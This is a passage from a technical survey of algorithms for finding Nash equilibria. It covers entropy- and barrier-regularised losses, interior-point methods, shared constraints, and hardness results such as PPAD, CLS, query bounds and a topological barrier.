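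Other losses for equilibria fail in the same way. The duality gap depends on the payoff of a best response, which is 0 here, but the best response to any single sampled coin earns 1. Gemp and colleagues plot the average sampled gap for Chicken, a game much like the two drivers', and its mixed equilibrium doesn't appear as a minimum.

Squaring is also nonlinear, so squaring a sampled gradient gives a biased estimate. In the example, the squared length of Πg is 2 for both samples, although the true gradient is zero. Gemp and colleagues therefore draw two independent samples per player and use the product (Πg⁽¹⁾) · (Πg⁽²⁾). In the example, this product is 2 or −2 with equal chance, so its average is zero, the correct value. One can also estimate each gradient from a single payoff by sampling the player's own action too, but the estimates then vary much more. The range of the estimated loss grows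 with the cube of the number of actions instead of linearly.

### Entropy for the equilibria on faces

The loss L misses equilibria where some unused action is worse, such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Gemp and colleagues add the entropy bonus to each player's payoff, which adds −τ(log x + 1) to the gradient. The player knows x exactly, so this term needs no sampling, and the estimates stay unbiased. The zeros of the new loss L^τ are exactly the logit equilibria. For n players with m₁, …, mₙ actions, no player can gain more than

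τ log(m₁m₂⋯mₙ) + √(2n/η) √(L^τ)

in the original game, where η is the smallest weight. In their plots for Chicken, the pure equilibria are invisible at τ = 0 and appear as minima at slightly higher temperatures.

Small temperatures make the loss very steep. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and two players have two actions each. Even at an exact zero of L^τ, the formula guarantees a gain of at most 0.01 only if τ ≤ 0.0072. Gemp and colleagues show that every logit equilibrium then has probabilities above p/2, where p = e^(−1/τ), or about 10⁻⁶⁰ at τ = 0.0072. Their bound on the steepness of the loss grows roughly like 1/p.

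That constant enters their convergence theorem for a bandit algorithm that samples the loss across the strategy space and concentrates on promising regions. The theorem covers any normal-form game whose logit equilibria at the chosen temperature are all isolated, in a sense that one can check from the rank of a matrix. With high probability, the error after T samples shrinks like (log T / T) to the power 1/(k + 4), where k is the total number of actions of all players. For two players with two actions each, the power is 1/8, so making this term ten times smaller takes at least 10⁸ times as many samples.

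The experiments are more encouraging, though they test the entropy term only on a small scale. In a symmetric game with seven players and two actions, the loss without entropy captured four of five apparent equilibria, and the version with entropy also captured the fifth, which is pure. Gemp and colleagues also ran stochastic gradient descent on four larger games with two to six players, but at τ = 0, which removes the entropy term. It was competitive with established methods such as regret matching and in some cases better. In the two Blotto games, where players divide resources among contests, it slowed near saddle points with a small but positive error.

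### Equilibria from eigenvalues

Minimizing a loss finds at most one equilibrium per run. In later work, Gemp writes the conditions as polynomial equations, which one can solve for all equilibria at once. Shannon entropy won't do, because its gradient contains a logarithm. Tsallis entropy has the gradient −γxᵢ^τ, where γ is a weight and τ lies between 0 and 1. The game's payoffs must be positive and at most 1, and γ equals the player's number of actions m. If 1/τ is a whole number, the substitution wᵢ = xᵢ^τ turns the equilibrium conditions

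Π(v − m x^τ) = 0

into polynomial equations of degree (n − 1)/τ for n players.

For two players and τ = 1 the equations are linear, so ordinary least squares solves them quickly, but the answer is crude. In the drivers' game, with payoffs rescaled to the required range, both drivers go with probability 0.48, while the equilibrium probability is 1/3. Gemp's bound on a player's gain, mτ log m at an exact solution, is 1.39 for two actions. The bound is uninformative at this temperature because no player can gain more than 1. On 10,000 random games of each size, least squares did better than the even mix when players had few actions, but the advantage faded as the number of actions grew to 10.

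For smaller τ, the method treats each product of unknowns, such as w₁w₂, as a separate unknown, which makes the equations linear again. Multiplying the original equations by further products of the unknowns gives more equations that are linear in the same way. Some solutions of this larger system don't correspond to any strategy, and an eigenvalue problem picks out the ones that do. Its eigenvalues are the values that one of the original unknowns takes at the equilibria. Gemp uses stochastic linear algebra routines that read only some of the rows at a time.

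On Chicken, the method found all three equilibria in 90% of 100 trials when it used all the rows, and in 79% when it used about a quarter of them. These are equilibria of the changed game, and in this test they were still some distance from the originals. At one of them, both players swerve with probability 0.597, compared with 0.667 in the original game. Lowering τ would bring them closer, but the number of rows and columns grows like 1/τ raised to the total number of actions. Even for Chicken, halving τ makes each side of the matrix about 16 times longer.

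### One square for each action

Tatarenko and Etesami build on the loss of Gemp and colleagues but remove the sum constraint by dropping each player's last probability. They study games on simplices in which payoffs are sums of interactions between pairs of players, and they don't assume monotonicity. For each action j other than the last, let

rⱼ = vⱼ − v_last − τ log(xⱼ/x_last).

All of these are zero exactly at a logit equilibrium. Minimizing the sum of their squares can fail, because the gradients of different squares can cancel at a point where none of the squares is zero. This happens in the drivers' game below τ ≈ 0.73, where the sum has three separate zeros and must have saddle points between them.

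A single square doesn't have this problem. Its gradient is 2rⱼ times the gradient of rⱼ, and rⱼ always changes with xⱼ, at rate −τ/xⱼ − τ/x_last, so the gradient can vanish only where rⱼ = 0. Tatarenko and Etesami prove that, for small enough τ, the points that are stationary for all the squares at once are exactly the logit equilibria. They work on a slightly shrunken simplex and show that, at every point on its boundary, the entropy term makes at least one square decrease in some direction into the set. The shrinking matters only in theory, because their conditions for the drivers' game require τ < 1/49, which puts the boundary at a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent.

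The theorem doesn't say how to find such a point. In general, finding even an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game is computationally hard, so Tatarenko and Etesami offer two heuristics:

- **Descent on the sum of squares.** The players exchange estimates of the whole profile and take projected gradient steps. The estimates converge to a stationary point of the sum, and if it is not an equilibrium, the players start again elsewhere.
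- **Repeating the logit formula.** The players put their current estimates into the formula and average the results with those of the others. If this converges, the limit is an approximate equilibrium, but it need not converge.

Without the averaging, the second heuristic fails on the drivers' game at τ = 0.2. If both drivers start with the same probability and update simultaneously, they end up alternating between both going with probability 0.993 and both going with probability 0.00005. In Tatarenko and Etesami's simulations, both heuristics approached the mixed equilibrium at 1/3. (The objective they print for this game has −4 where the payoffs give 1.)

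### Logarithmic barriers

A logarithmic barrier replaces entropy with the bonus μ Σ log xᵢ, where μ > 0. It falls to minus infinity as any probability goes to zero. At an equilibrium of the changed game, vᵢ + μ/xᵢ has the same value a for every action, so

xᵢ (a − vᵢ) = μ.

Adding these equations over the player's n actions shows that a exceeds the player's average payoff by nμ. Since a is above every vᵢ, the player can gain less than nμ by changing strategy in the original game. The corresponding bound for entropy, τ log n, is smaller when there are many actions, but the barrier keeps the probabilities of bad actions much larger than entropy does.

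| Weight, τ or μ | Worse action's probability with entropy | With the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.0099 |

Methods that update the probabilities directly have to take small steps where the bonus curves sharply. The curvature in xᵢ is τ/xᵢ for entropy and μ/xᵢ² for the barrier. In the last row, at weight 0.01, it is about 10⁴¹ for entropy and about 100 for the barrier.

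For general inequalities φⱼ(x) ≤ 0, the barrier is μ Σ log(−φⱼ(x)), which is defined only where every inequality holds strictly. Splitting Σxᵢ = 1 into two inequalities puts log(1 − Σxᵢ) + log(Σxᵢ − 1) in the barrier, and these two terms are never both defined. Loosening both inequalities by a small δ gives a thin slab around the simplex that does have an interior, but the barrier's curvature across the slab is at least 2μ/δ², and the solutions no longer sum exactly to 1. It is better to keep the equation out of the barrier or to remove it by a change of coordinates.

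### A first-order interior-point method

Interior-point methods lower μ step by step and follow the solutions of the changed problem, which form the central path. Classical versions use Newton's method and need second derivatives or, for games, the game Jacobian. Yang, Jordan and Chavdarova (2022), in *Solving Constrained Variational Inequalities via a First-order Interior Point-based Method*, propose ACVI, which uses only ω. It works for monotone variational inequalities with convex inequality and linear equality constraints, and the feasible set needs only a non-empty relative interior.

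ACVI keeps two copies of the profile. The copy z always satisfies the equations, the copy w always satisfies the inequalities strictly, and a vector λ of multipliers pulls them together. On a product of simplices, let e be the profile in which every player mixes evenly, let Π subtract each player's mean, and let β > 0 be a fixed parameter. One inner step is:

1. Find z with z + Πω(z)/β = Π(w − λ/β) + e.
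2. Set c = z + λ/β and then wᵢ = (cᵢ + √(cᵢ² + 4μ/β))/2 for every action.
3. Add β(z − w) to λ.

The formula in step 2 gives the w that minimizes −μ Σ log wᵢ + (β/2)‖w − c‖². After K inner steps, the method multiplies μ by a factor below 1 and continues from the current w and λ.

Step 1 is a gradient step of size 1/β that uses the gradient at the point where it arrives. In matching pennies, this stops the outward spiral. With β = 1, μ = 0.01 and λ = 0, if w starts at heads probabilities of 0.8 for player 1 and 0.5 for player 2, step 1 moves them to 0.56 and 0.62, less than half as far from the equilibrium. Step 2 turns player 1's strategy (0.56, 0.44) into (0.577, 0.462), whose entries are positive but sum to 1.04, and step 3 adjusts λ to reduce the mismatch.

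Yang and colleagues prove that the gap of the last iterate falls like 1/√K for monotone games with Lipschitz ω, provided that ω(z) · (z − z\*) is at least a fixed positive multiple of the distance from z to the equilibrium z\* on a set slightly larger than the feasible one. They argue that violations of this condition are rare among smooth games. But in every matrix game with a fully mixed equilibrium the product is zero at all profiles, so the theorem doesn't cover matching pennies.

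The follow-up by Chavdarova, Pagliardini and colleagues (2022), *A Primal-dual Approach for Solving Variational Inequalities with General-form Constraints*, removes this condition and the Lipschitz assumption and keeps the same rate. It still needs either ω to be strictly monotone or one of the inequalities to be strictly convex, so that the central path exists. In a matrix game ω isn't strictly monotone, but one can always add a strictly convex inequality that leaves the feasible set unchanged. For two simplices, ‖z‖² ≤ 3 works because no pair of strategies has a squared length above 2.

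Chavdarova and colleagues also allow steps 1 and 2 to be solved approximately, starting each solve from the previous answer, which helps when ω is nonlinear and step 1 has no formula. The 1/√K rate still holds if ω is Lipschitz and the errors shrink fast enough. In their experiments, many approximate steps often took less time than fewer exact ones.

ACVI works well as μ shrinks because the formula in step 2 has a limit at μ = 0, namely wᵢ = max(cᵢ, 0). This limit is a projection onto the set defined by the inequalities. When that projection is easy to compute, Chavdarova and colleagues use it in place of the barrier, which removes μ, and prove the same rate. For a simplex, the projection only sets negative entries to zero.

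The evidence on simplices comes from one family of games with 500 actions per player,

f(x, y) = η x·x + (1 − η) x·y − η y·y.

ACVI took less time than projected GDA, extragradient and two other projected methods, but the test favors it. Both players mix evenly at equilibrium for every η, so faces play no role near the solution. Yang and colleagues also note that their projection routine slows the other methods down when there are equality constraints.

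### Newton steps with a barrier

*Newton and interior-point methods for (constrained) nonconvex-nonconcave minmax optimization* (Chinchilla, Yang and Hespanha, 2022) treats problems where f need not be convex in x or concave in y. It leaves the equality constraints unchanged, gives each inequality a slack variable s ≥ 0 that measures how far it is from being tight, and puts a barrier only on the slacks. It then applies Newton's method to the first-order conditions, in which each slack times its multiplier equals a barrier parameter b. On a simplex the slacks are the probabilities, so this condition is the equation xᵢ(a − vᵢ) = μ again, with b for μ. The method slowly lowers b to zero and cuts each step short enough to keep all slacks and multipliers positive.

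Because plain Newton steps can converge to any point that satisfies the first-order conditions, Chinchilla and colleagues add ε_x to the diagonal of x's block of second derivatives and subtract ε_y from the diagonal of y's. The shifts must at least make the local quadratic problem solvable, which is enough when one only minimizes. With two players it isn't, as they show with

f = 1.5x² − 4xy + y².

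The origin is not a solution, because y is at a minimum of the function it should maximize. With ε_x = 0 and ε_y = 4, the quadratic problem has a solution, but the origin still attracts the method. With ε_y still at 4, the origin repels the method only when ε_x is above 11. A large shift turns the step in x into a small gradient step, so avoiding the wrong points means losing some of Newton's speed.

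With suitable shifts, only local minmax points attract the iteration. At these points, y is a strict local maximizer and x locally minimizes the value after y has responded. Local minmax points include every strict local Nash equilibrium with definite curvature, but x's own curvature can be negative at one, so the method can stop where x would gain by deviating alone. The guarantee is local and assumes that there are no ties, and the method may never converge from a given start. In a pursuit game, the version without the guarantee settled on a point where the evader failed to escape, while the version with the guarantee found an escape.

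In a matrix game, each player's payoff is linear in that player's own strategy, so at a fully mixed equilibrium all the curvature comes from the barrier. In matching pennies this curvature is 4b for each probability, and it shrinks to zero as b does. The Newton step still works in this game because the mixed derivatives keep its equations solvable.

### Constraints that the players share

Barriers are most useful when the players share a constraint. Suppose each player in a finite game mixes over actions, and the expected value of a cost that depends on everyone's actions must stay below a limit. This constraint is linear in each player's strategy when the others are fixed, but it involves products of different players' probabilities. The set of allowed strategy profiles is therefore usually not convex, and projecting onto it can be hard.

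Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, handle the two kinds of constraint differently. Each player projects onto the player's own strategy set, and only the shared constraints cⱼ(x) ≥ αⱼ get a barrier. All players update simultaneously with

xᵢ ← P(xᵢ + γ ∇ᵢ[uᵢ(x) + η Σⱼ log(cⱼ(x) − αⱼ)]),

where uᵢ is player i's payoff and ∇ᵢ the gradient in player i's strategy. It doesn't matter that the simplices have no interior, because a strictly feasible start only has to satisfy the shared constraints strictly.

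The convergence theorem covers potential games, where one function describes every player's incentives. The barrier is the same for all players, so adding it to that function gives a potential for the modified game, and the simultaneous updates are gradient ascent on that potential. The theorem also assumes that payoffs and constraints are concave in each player's own strategy, and that some direction loosens each nearly tight constraint at or above a minimum rate. Under these conditions, with η = ε, at least one of the first O(ε⁻³) iterates is feasible and no player can gain more than ε by deviating from it. For the same class of games without shared constraints, O(ε⁻²) steps are enough.

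The extra factor comes from the barrier. A player with an incentive to move toward a constraint stops where the barrier's gradient cancels that incentive, at a distance from the limit roughly proportional to η. The barrier's curvature there is roughly proportional to 1/η, so the steps must shrink in proportion to η. The benefit is that every iterate satisfies the shared constraints, which matters if they are safety limits that the players must not break while learning. In a routing game with five players and two links of limited capacity, the players approached an equilibrium, and the flows stayed within the limits throughout.

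The players must start from a strictly feasible profile, and finding one is NP-hard in general, even for two players and bilinear constraints. If the shared constraint is an equation, such as a fixed total that several players must supply together, no strictly feasible profile exists, so the barrier is not defined anywhere. The same happens when the equation of a simplex is split into two inequalities.

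## Limits on what any method can guarantee

Two-player zero-sum matrix games are easy for a computer, even when gradient methods are slow on them. Player 1 wants the strategy with the smallest worst-case loss v:

minimize v subject to (Aᵀx)ⱼ ≤ v for every j, Σᵢ xᵢ = 1 and x ≥ 0.

This is a linear program. Its dual is player 2's problem, to maximize w subject to (Ay)ᵢ ≥ w for every i, so the duality gap v − w is zero at the optimum. In the coin game where the payer can choose a flat payment of 1/4, the payer's constraints are x₁ + x₃/4 ≤ v and x₂ + x₃/4 ≤ v, and the smallest v is 1/4, at x = (0, 0, 1). Linear programs can contain equations, so the simplex's lack of an interior is not a problem. Known algorithms solve linear programs exactly in a number of operations that is polynomial in the number of digits of the payoffs. This bound also applies to the three-action game on which extragradient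 took millions of steps to halve its distance from equilibrium.

### PPAD and general two-player games

Nobody knows a comparably fast algorithm for two-player games that aren't zero-sum, and there is evidence that none exists. The evidence comes from a class of search problems called PPAD (polynomial parity argument, directed version).

The basic problem in the class is End-of-the-Line. It concerns a directed graph with 2ᴺ nodes in which every node has at most one incoming and one outgoing edge, so the graph consists of separate lines and loops. The graph is too large to write down, but a short program computes any node's successor and predecessor. One node is known to start a line. Every line has two ends, so another end must exist, and the task is to find one. Following the line from the known node works but can take about 2ᴺ steps.

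A problem is in PPAD if one can efficiently translate it into End-of-the-Line, and it is PPAD-hard if one can efficiently translate End-of-the-Line into it. A fast algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD. Most researchers expect that no such algorithm exists, but no one has proved this.

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is in PPAD because the Lemke–Howson path is a line of this kind, where each pivot is quick to compute and determinants give the path a direction. As Soleymani and colleagues recall, two 2009 papers, by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou and by Chen, Deng and Teng, showed that the problem is also PPAD-hard. This holds even for approximate equilibria, in which each player may still gain up to ε by switching strategies, when ε shrinks only polynomially with the number of actions.

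Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard to solve as general two-player games, because any two-player game becomes zero-sum if one adds a third player who has a single action and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two.

### Smooth zero-sum games on a hypercube

In a matrix game each player's cost is linear in that player's strategy. Suppose instead that player 1 minimizes and player 2 maximizes a smooth function f(x, y) that need not be convex in x or concave in y. Finding a first-order Nash equilibrium approximately means finding a feasible (x, y) with

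∇ₓf · (x − x′) ≤ ε and ∇ᵧf · (y′ − y) ≤ ε for all feasible x′ and y′.

With one player, projected gradient descent solves this problem within O(1/ε²) gradient evaluations. A solution still always exists with two players, but several results show that finding one is much harder. In the table, d is the number of variables per player.

| Date | Feasible set | Function f | Accuracy ε | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
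| 2021 | Part of a hypercube, with constraints that couple the players | Smooth | Polynomially small in d | PPAD-hard, and exponentially many queries |
| February 2026 | Hypercube | Smooth | Polynomially small in d | PPAD-hard |
| May 2026 | Hypercube | Smooth | Polynomially small in d | Exponentially many queries |
| June 2026 | Hypercube | Quadratic polynomial | Polynomially small in d | PPAD-hard |
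| October 2026 | Unit square, d = 1 | Smooth | Exponentially small in the input length | CLS-hard (a class within PPAD) |

The 2021 result is by Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis. Later papers simplified its proof to one formula,

f(x, y) = F(x) · (x − y),

where F is the map of a variational inequality that is hard to solve. Player 2's gradient is −F(x), and player 1's is F(x) plus an error term proportional to x − y. A shared constraint keeps x close to y, so the error is negligible and both players face the variational inequality for F. Without the shared constraint, this f would be easy, because it is linear in y. Functions that are concave in y have algorithms whose running time is polynomial in d and 1/ε when the players' feasible sets are independent.

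If the constraint is replaced by a reward to player 2 for imitating player 1, then in a zero-sum game player 1 gains by moving away from player 2. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) therefore lets the imitation fail in a controlled way. The proof starts from a circuit whose wires can carry 0, 1 or an undefined value, and whose gates feed back into one another. Finding consistent values for the wires is PPAD-hard. Each wire gets a block of variables for each player, and it carries 1 if the two blocks are far apart and 0 if they are close.

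The difficulty is that a wire's variables also affect the gates it feeds into, and this adds an unwanted term to their gradients, of unknown strength Δ. Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore make n copies of every block and add to f the terms

Mᵢ ‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖²,

where the Mᵢ form an evenly spaced grid of guesses for −Δ, from negative to positive. In copy i, the two effects combine into a force of strength Mᵢ + Δ. If this is far from zero, one player chases and the other flees. On an interval the flight ends at an endpoint, so both players end up close together, at a distance of order 1/|Mᵢ + Δ| or less. Over n copies these distances add up to order log n. Δ itself comes from such distances, so it is also at most of order log n, while the grid of guesses has a width proportional to n. Some guesses must therefore be nearly right.

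In the copies with the right guesses, the only other term that matters appears when the wire should carry 1, and it contains the 2021 formula with a linear variational inequality inside. Either the players' blocks are far apart and the wire correctly carries 1, or they are close and the copy solves the variational inequality. Every approximate equilibrium therefore contains a solution to one of two PPAD-hard problems.

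If PPAD contains problems without fast algorithms, no method can find approximate first-order equilibria on hypercubes in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. This is a worst-case result for large d. The games in the proof have more than 2⁶⁴ copies of every block, so we can't use the result to predict how long a method takes on a typical game.

### Counting queries

PPAD-hardness rules out polynomial-time algorithms only if P ≠ PPAD. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, May 2026) proves a lower bound without this assumption for algorithms that learn about f only by querying its value and gradient at chosen points. On the hypercube, with ε polynomially small in d, any such algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in some fixed power of d, however much it computes between queries.

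The February proof can't give a lower bound on queries because an algorithm that knows the whole circuit needs none. Bernasconi and colleagues add a new type of gate that computes its output from a hidden function on strings of bits. They extend the hidden function smoothly to the points between the strings, so that evaluating the extension at any point requires at most one of its original values. One query to f therefore reveals only polynomially many values of the hidden function. The hidden function encodes a fixed-point problem for which Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved an exponential lower bound in 1989.

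The same holds for algorithms that also use second derivatives, or derivatives up to any fixed order, so second-order methods don't avoid the bound by using the game Jacobian. But the power of d is tiny. The sizes in the proof give roughly d^(1/36), which is about 1.5 for a million variables, so the bound matters only for extremely large problems.

### Quadratic payoffs

In June 2026, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues showed in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* that the problem on the hypercube stays PPAD-hard, for polynomially small ε, even when f is a quadratic polynomial. In that case the game gradient is affine in the strategies and the game Jacobian is constant.

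The reduction first turns the circuit into a polynomial of degree 3, in which some of player 1's variables simulate the gates. The terms have weights 1, δ and δ² for a small δ, so the lighter terms barely affect the variables that the heavier terms determine.

To get from degree 3 to degree 2, they replace each cube θ³ with

P(θ, z) = Σᵢ (6i/m²)(θ − i/m) zᵢ, for i from 1 to m,

where player 2 controls the new variables zᵢ. Player 2 sets zᵢ to 1 if θ is above i/m and to 0 if it is below. The derivative of P with respect to θ is then a staircase that approximates 3θ², the derivative of θ³. For m = 10 and θ = 0.55, the staircase has height 0.90 and 3θ² is 0.9075. Gradients are all that matter for a first-order equilibrium, so the replacement changes almost nothing.

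A similar trick replaces squares such as x² with x · x′, where x′ is a copy of x, and adds a variable for the opponent that penalizes any difference between the two. The final polynomial is linear in each variable separately, and each variable appears in at most three terms.

### One variable per player

All of these constructions need many variables. When each player has only one variable, the players together choose a point in the unit square, and a grid search finds an approximate equilibrium with about 1/ε² evaluations. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) settles whether a much faster method can run in time polynomial in log(1/ε), the number of digits of accuracy.

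The hardness result involves the class CLS, short for "continuous local search". Its basic problem is End-of-the-Line with a score on every node that rises along every edge. The score may make the problem easier. CLS is contained in PPAD, so CLS-hardness is weaker evidence of intractability than PPAD-hardness. Still, a running time polynomial in log(1/ε) would give fast algorithms for everything in CLS.

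The proof draws the lines of the graph as paths on a fine grid in the square, each moving only right or up. It chooses the values of f along and around each path so that the players' gradients never both vanish there, and approximate equilibria appear only at path ends that solve the original problem. It uses a special design at the corner where the given line starts so that this corner isn't an equilibrium. Kalavasis and colleagues follow an earlier proof for minimization, but they had to design new pieces of path for the maximizing player. Away from the faces, they can reuse the earlier proof's gradient estimates, because a point there is stationary for two minimizers exactly when it is stationary for a minimizer and a maximizer. This fails on the faces, because the maximizer moves in the opposite direction from a minimizer, so they check each piece of path there separately.

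Hiding a single path also gives an unconditional lower bound. Any deterministic algorithm needs on the order of 1/√ε queries in the worst case to reach error ε, measured as the distance moved in one projected GDA step of size 1.

### From hypercubes to simplices

Dropping one coordinate from each simplex turns a product of two-action simplices into a hypercube. If f is linear in each variable separately, it defines a finite game between two teams. Each team member has two actions and controls one variable, and members of a team choose independently but receive the same payoff. As in any normal-form game, the first-order equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria, so the quadratic hardness result carries over. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that finding approximate Nash equilibria is PPAD-hard in two-team zero-sum polymatrix games, where payoffs are sums over pairs of players, even if every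 player has two actions and interacts with at most three others.

These limits also apply to large simplices, with two players per team. Each team in the original game splits into two groups whose members don't interact with one another. One new player stands in for each group, choosing a member and an action for that member. A side game of hide-and-seek between opposing players makes each player choose all members of the group about equally often. Otherwise a player could ignore the members with awkward incentives. The four players' equilibrium strategies then give an equilibrium of the original game.

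With a single large simplex on each side, the situation is different:

- **Matrix games.** A linear program solves them.
- **Quadratic payoffs.** For a fixed error ε, Bernasconi and colleagues note in the paper on queries that an algorithm of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta can be adapted. If one draws about log(n)/ε² actions from an equilibrium strategy with n actions, the sample's frequencies give nearly the same gradients as the strategy itself. Trying all such samples takes about n^(log n/ε²) steps, which is more than polynomial but less than exponential. On a hypercube the same idea fails, because one needs a sample for each of the d simplices and the number of combinations is exponential in d.
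- **General smooth payoffs.** The result for the unit square carries over. Let f depend only on x₁ and y₁, and charge each player a fixed cost for probability on any action after the second. Moving that probability to the second action saves the cost and leaves x₁ or y₁ unchanged, so at an equilibrium each player uses only two actions. The problem is therefore CLS-hard for simplices of any size.

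The proofs for the d-dimensional hypercube don't transfer in this way. A small box fits inside a simplex, but one would have to extend f to the rest of the simplex without creating equilibria there.

### A loop of equilibria

Hardness results limit how fast a method can be. In November 2026, Soleymani and colleagues proved a limit for games whose first-order equilibria form a loop. It holds even with unlimited computation and full knowledge of the game.

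In their example, each player chooses a point in the cube [0, 1]³. Player 1 maximizes, and player 2 minimizes,

φ(x) + ½‖x − y‖², with φ(z) = z₁z₂ − z₁z₃ + z₂z₃ − z₂.

Player 2 wants to match player 1, so y = x at every equilibrium. The second term then has zero gradient, and x must satisfy the first-order condition for maximizing φ alone. On a cube, each coordinate's derivative must be zero between the limits and point outward at a limit. The gradient of φ is

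(z₂ − z₃, z₁ + z₃ − 1, z₂ − z₁).

It passes the test on six edges of the cube, for every t between 0 and 1:

| Edge | Gradient of φ |
|---|---|
| (t, 0, 0) | (0, t − 1, −t) |
| (1, t, 0) | (t, 0, t − 1) |
| (1, 1, t) | (1 − t, t, 0) |
| (t, 1, 1) | (0, t, 1 − t) |
| (0, t, 1) | (t − 1, 0, t) |
| (0, 0, t) | (−t, t − 1, 0) |

On each edge, the derivative in the moving coordinate is zero, and the gradient in the other two coordinates points outward at the faces that fix them. The edges join into a closed loop, and the only other equilibrium is the center (½, ½, ½), where the gradient vanishes. The loop exists because the normal cones at the faces allow outward-pointing gradients. If the payoff has degree 1, the equilibria always fill a product of intervals and single points, which has no hole.

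The theorem applies to any closed and bounded feasible set that can shrink continuously to a point within itself, as every convex set can. Let A be a closed subset with a hole, such as a loop. Then no sequence of continuous update rules can both

1. leave every point of A where it is, and
2. for every neighborhood of A, however thin, bring all starting points into it within some common number of steps.

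Suppose both conditions hold for a loop, and consider a disc inside the feasible set whose rim is the loop. After enough updates, the whole set lies in a thin tube around the loop and a small ball around the center. The rim hasn't moved, by condition 1. The updates are continuous, so the disc is still connected and can't be split between the tube and the ball. Since its rim is in the tube, all of it is. But a loop that runs once around a thin tube can't be the rim of a disc inside the tube, so the two conditions can't both hold. Soleymani and colleagues make this precise with cohomology, an algebraic way to detect holes, which also covers higher-dimensional holes.

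Condition 2 holds if A is stable, meaning that play starting close to A stays close, and play from every start approaches A. The theorem therefore also rules out this combination. There is also no continuous function that is zero exactly on A and decreases at every step elsewhere, though many convergence proofs rely on such a function. The result covers projected GDA with fixed or changing step sizes, and extragradient, optimistic and momentum methods, provided that any stored gradients or momentum return to the same resting value at every equilibrium.

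The theorem doesn't rule out convergence from every start. Suppose a single player maximizes φ on the cube by small projected gradient steps. Every start leads to a stationary point, and almost all lead to the loop. Near the center, deviations in two of the three independent directions grow by a factor of only 1 + γ per step. A start at distance r from the center therefore takes about log(1/r)/γ steps to get away, so no fixed number of steps is enough for all starts. The equilibrium set as a whole isn't stable either, because play that starts next to the center leaves its neighborhood.

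The barrier doesn't depend on the exact payoffs. In the example, the set of points whose projected step is at most ε long also has a hole when ε is small enough. The same holds, for a suitable range of ε, in every quadratic game close enough to the example.

Soleymani and colleagues list the ways around it:

- **Random or discontinuous updates.** The disc argument needs a continuous, deterministic rule. Whether a particular random or discontinuous method works is a separate question.
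- **Selecting one equilibrium.** A method that aims for a single equilibrium doesn't have to leave the others fixed. STON'R, for example, would stop immediately in this game, because the corner where it starts is on the loop.
- **Moving along the set.** Updates that carry play around the loop violate condition 1.
- **Memory.** A method can store extra variables in such a way that its resting states, strategies and memory together, have no hole.

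### Earlier results for finite games

The set of mixed equilibria can also have a hole in finite games. Soleymani and colleagues describe a 2023 theorem of Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues that relies on a finite game whose mixed equilibria form a circle. The game is degenerate, meaning it depends on exact ties between payoffs. This barrier can't arise in a zero-sum matrix game, because each player's equilibrium strategies form a convex set. The set of equilibria is therefore convex and has no hole.

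Players' limited information is another obstacle. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2003 that no dynamics can guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium in all games, even among games with a single equilibrium, if each player's rule depends only on that player's own payoff function and the history of play. Later work studied how randomness and memory affect this result.

Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues showed in 2020 that when players of a finite game use no-regret methods that minimize total past loss plus a penalty, such as plain multiplicative weights, only strict equilibria can be stable and attract play. Strict equilibria are always pure, so mixed equilibria, such as the one in matching pennies, can't stably attract play under these methods. Optimistic multiplicative weights corrects for the latest change in the gradient, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and it does converge to mixed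 equilibria in zero-sum matrix games.
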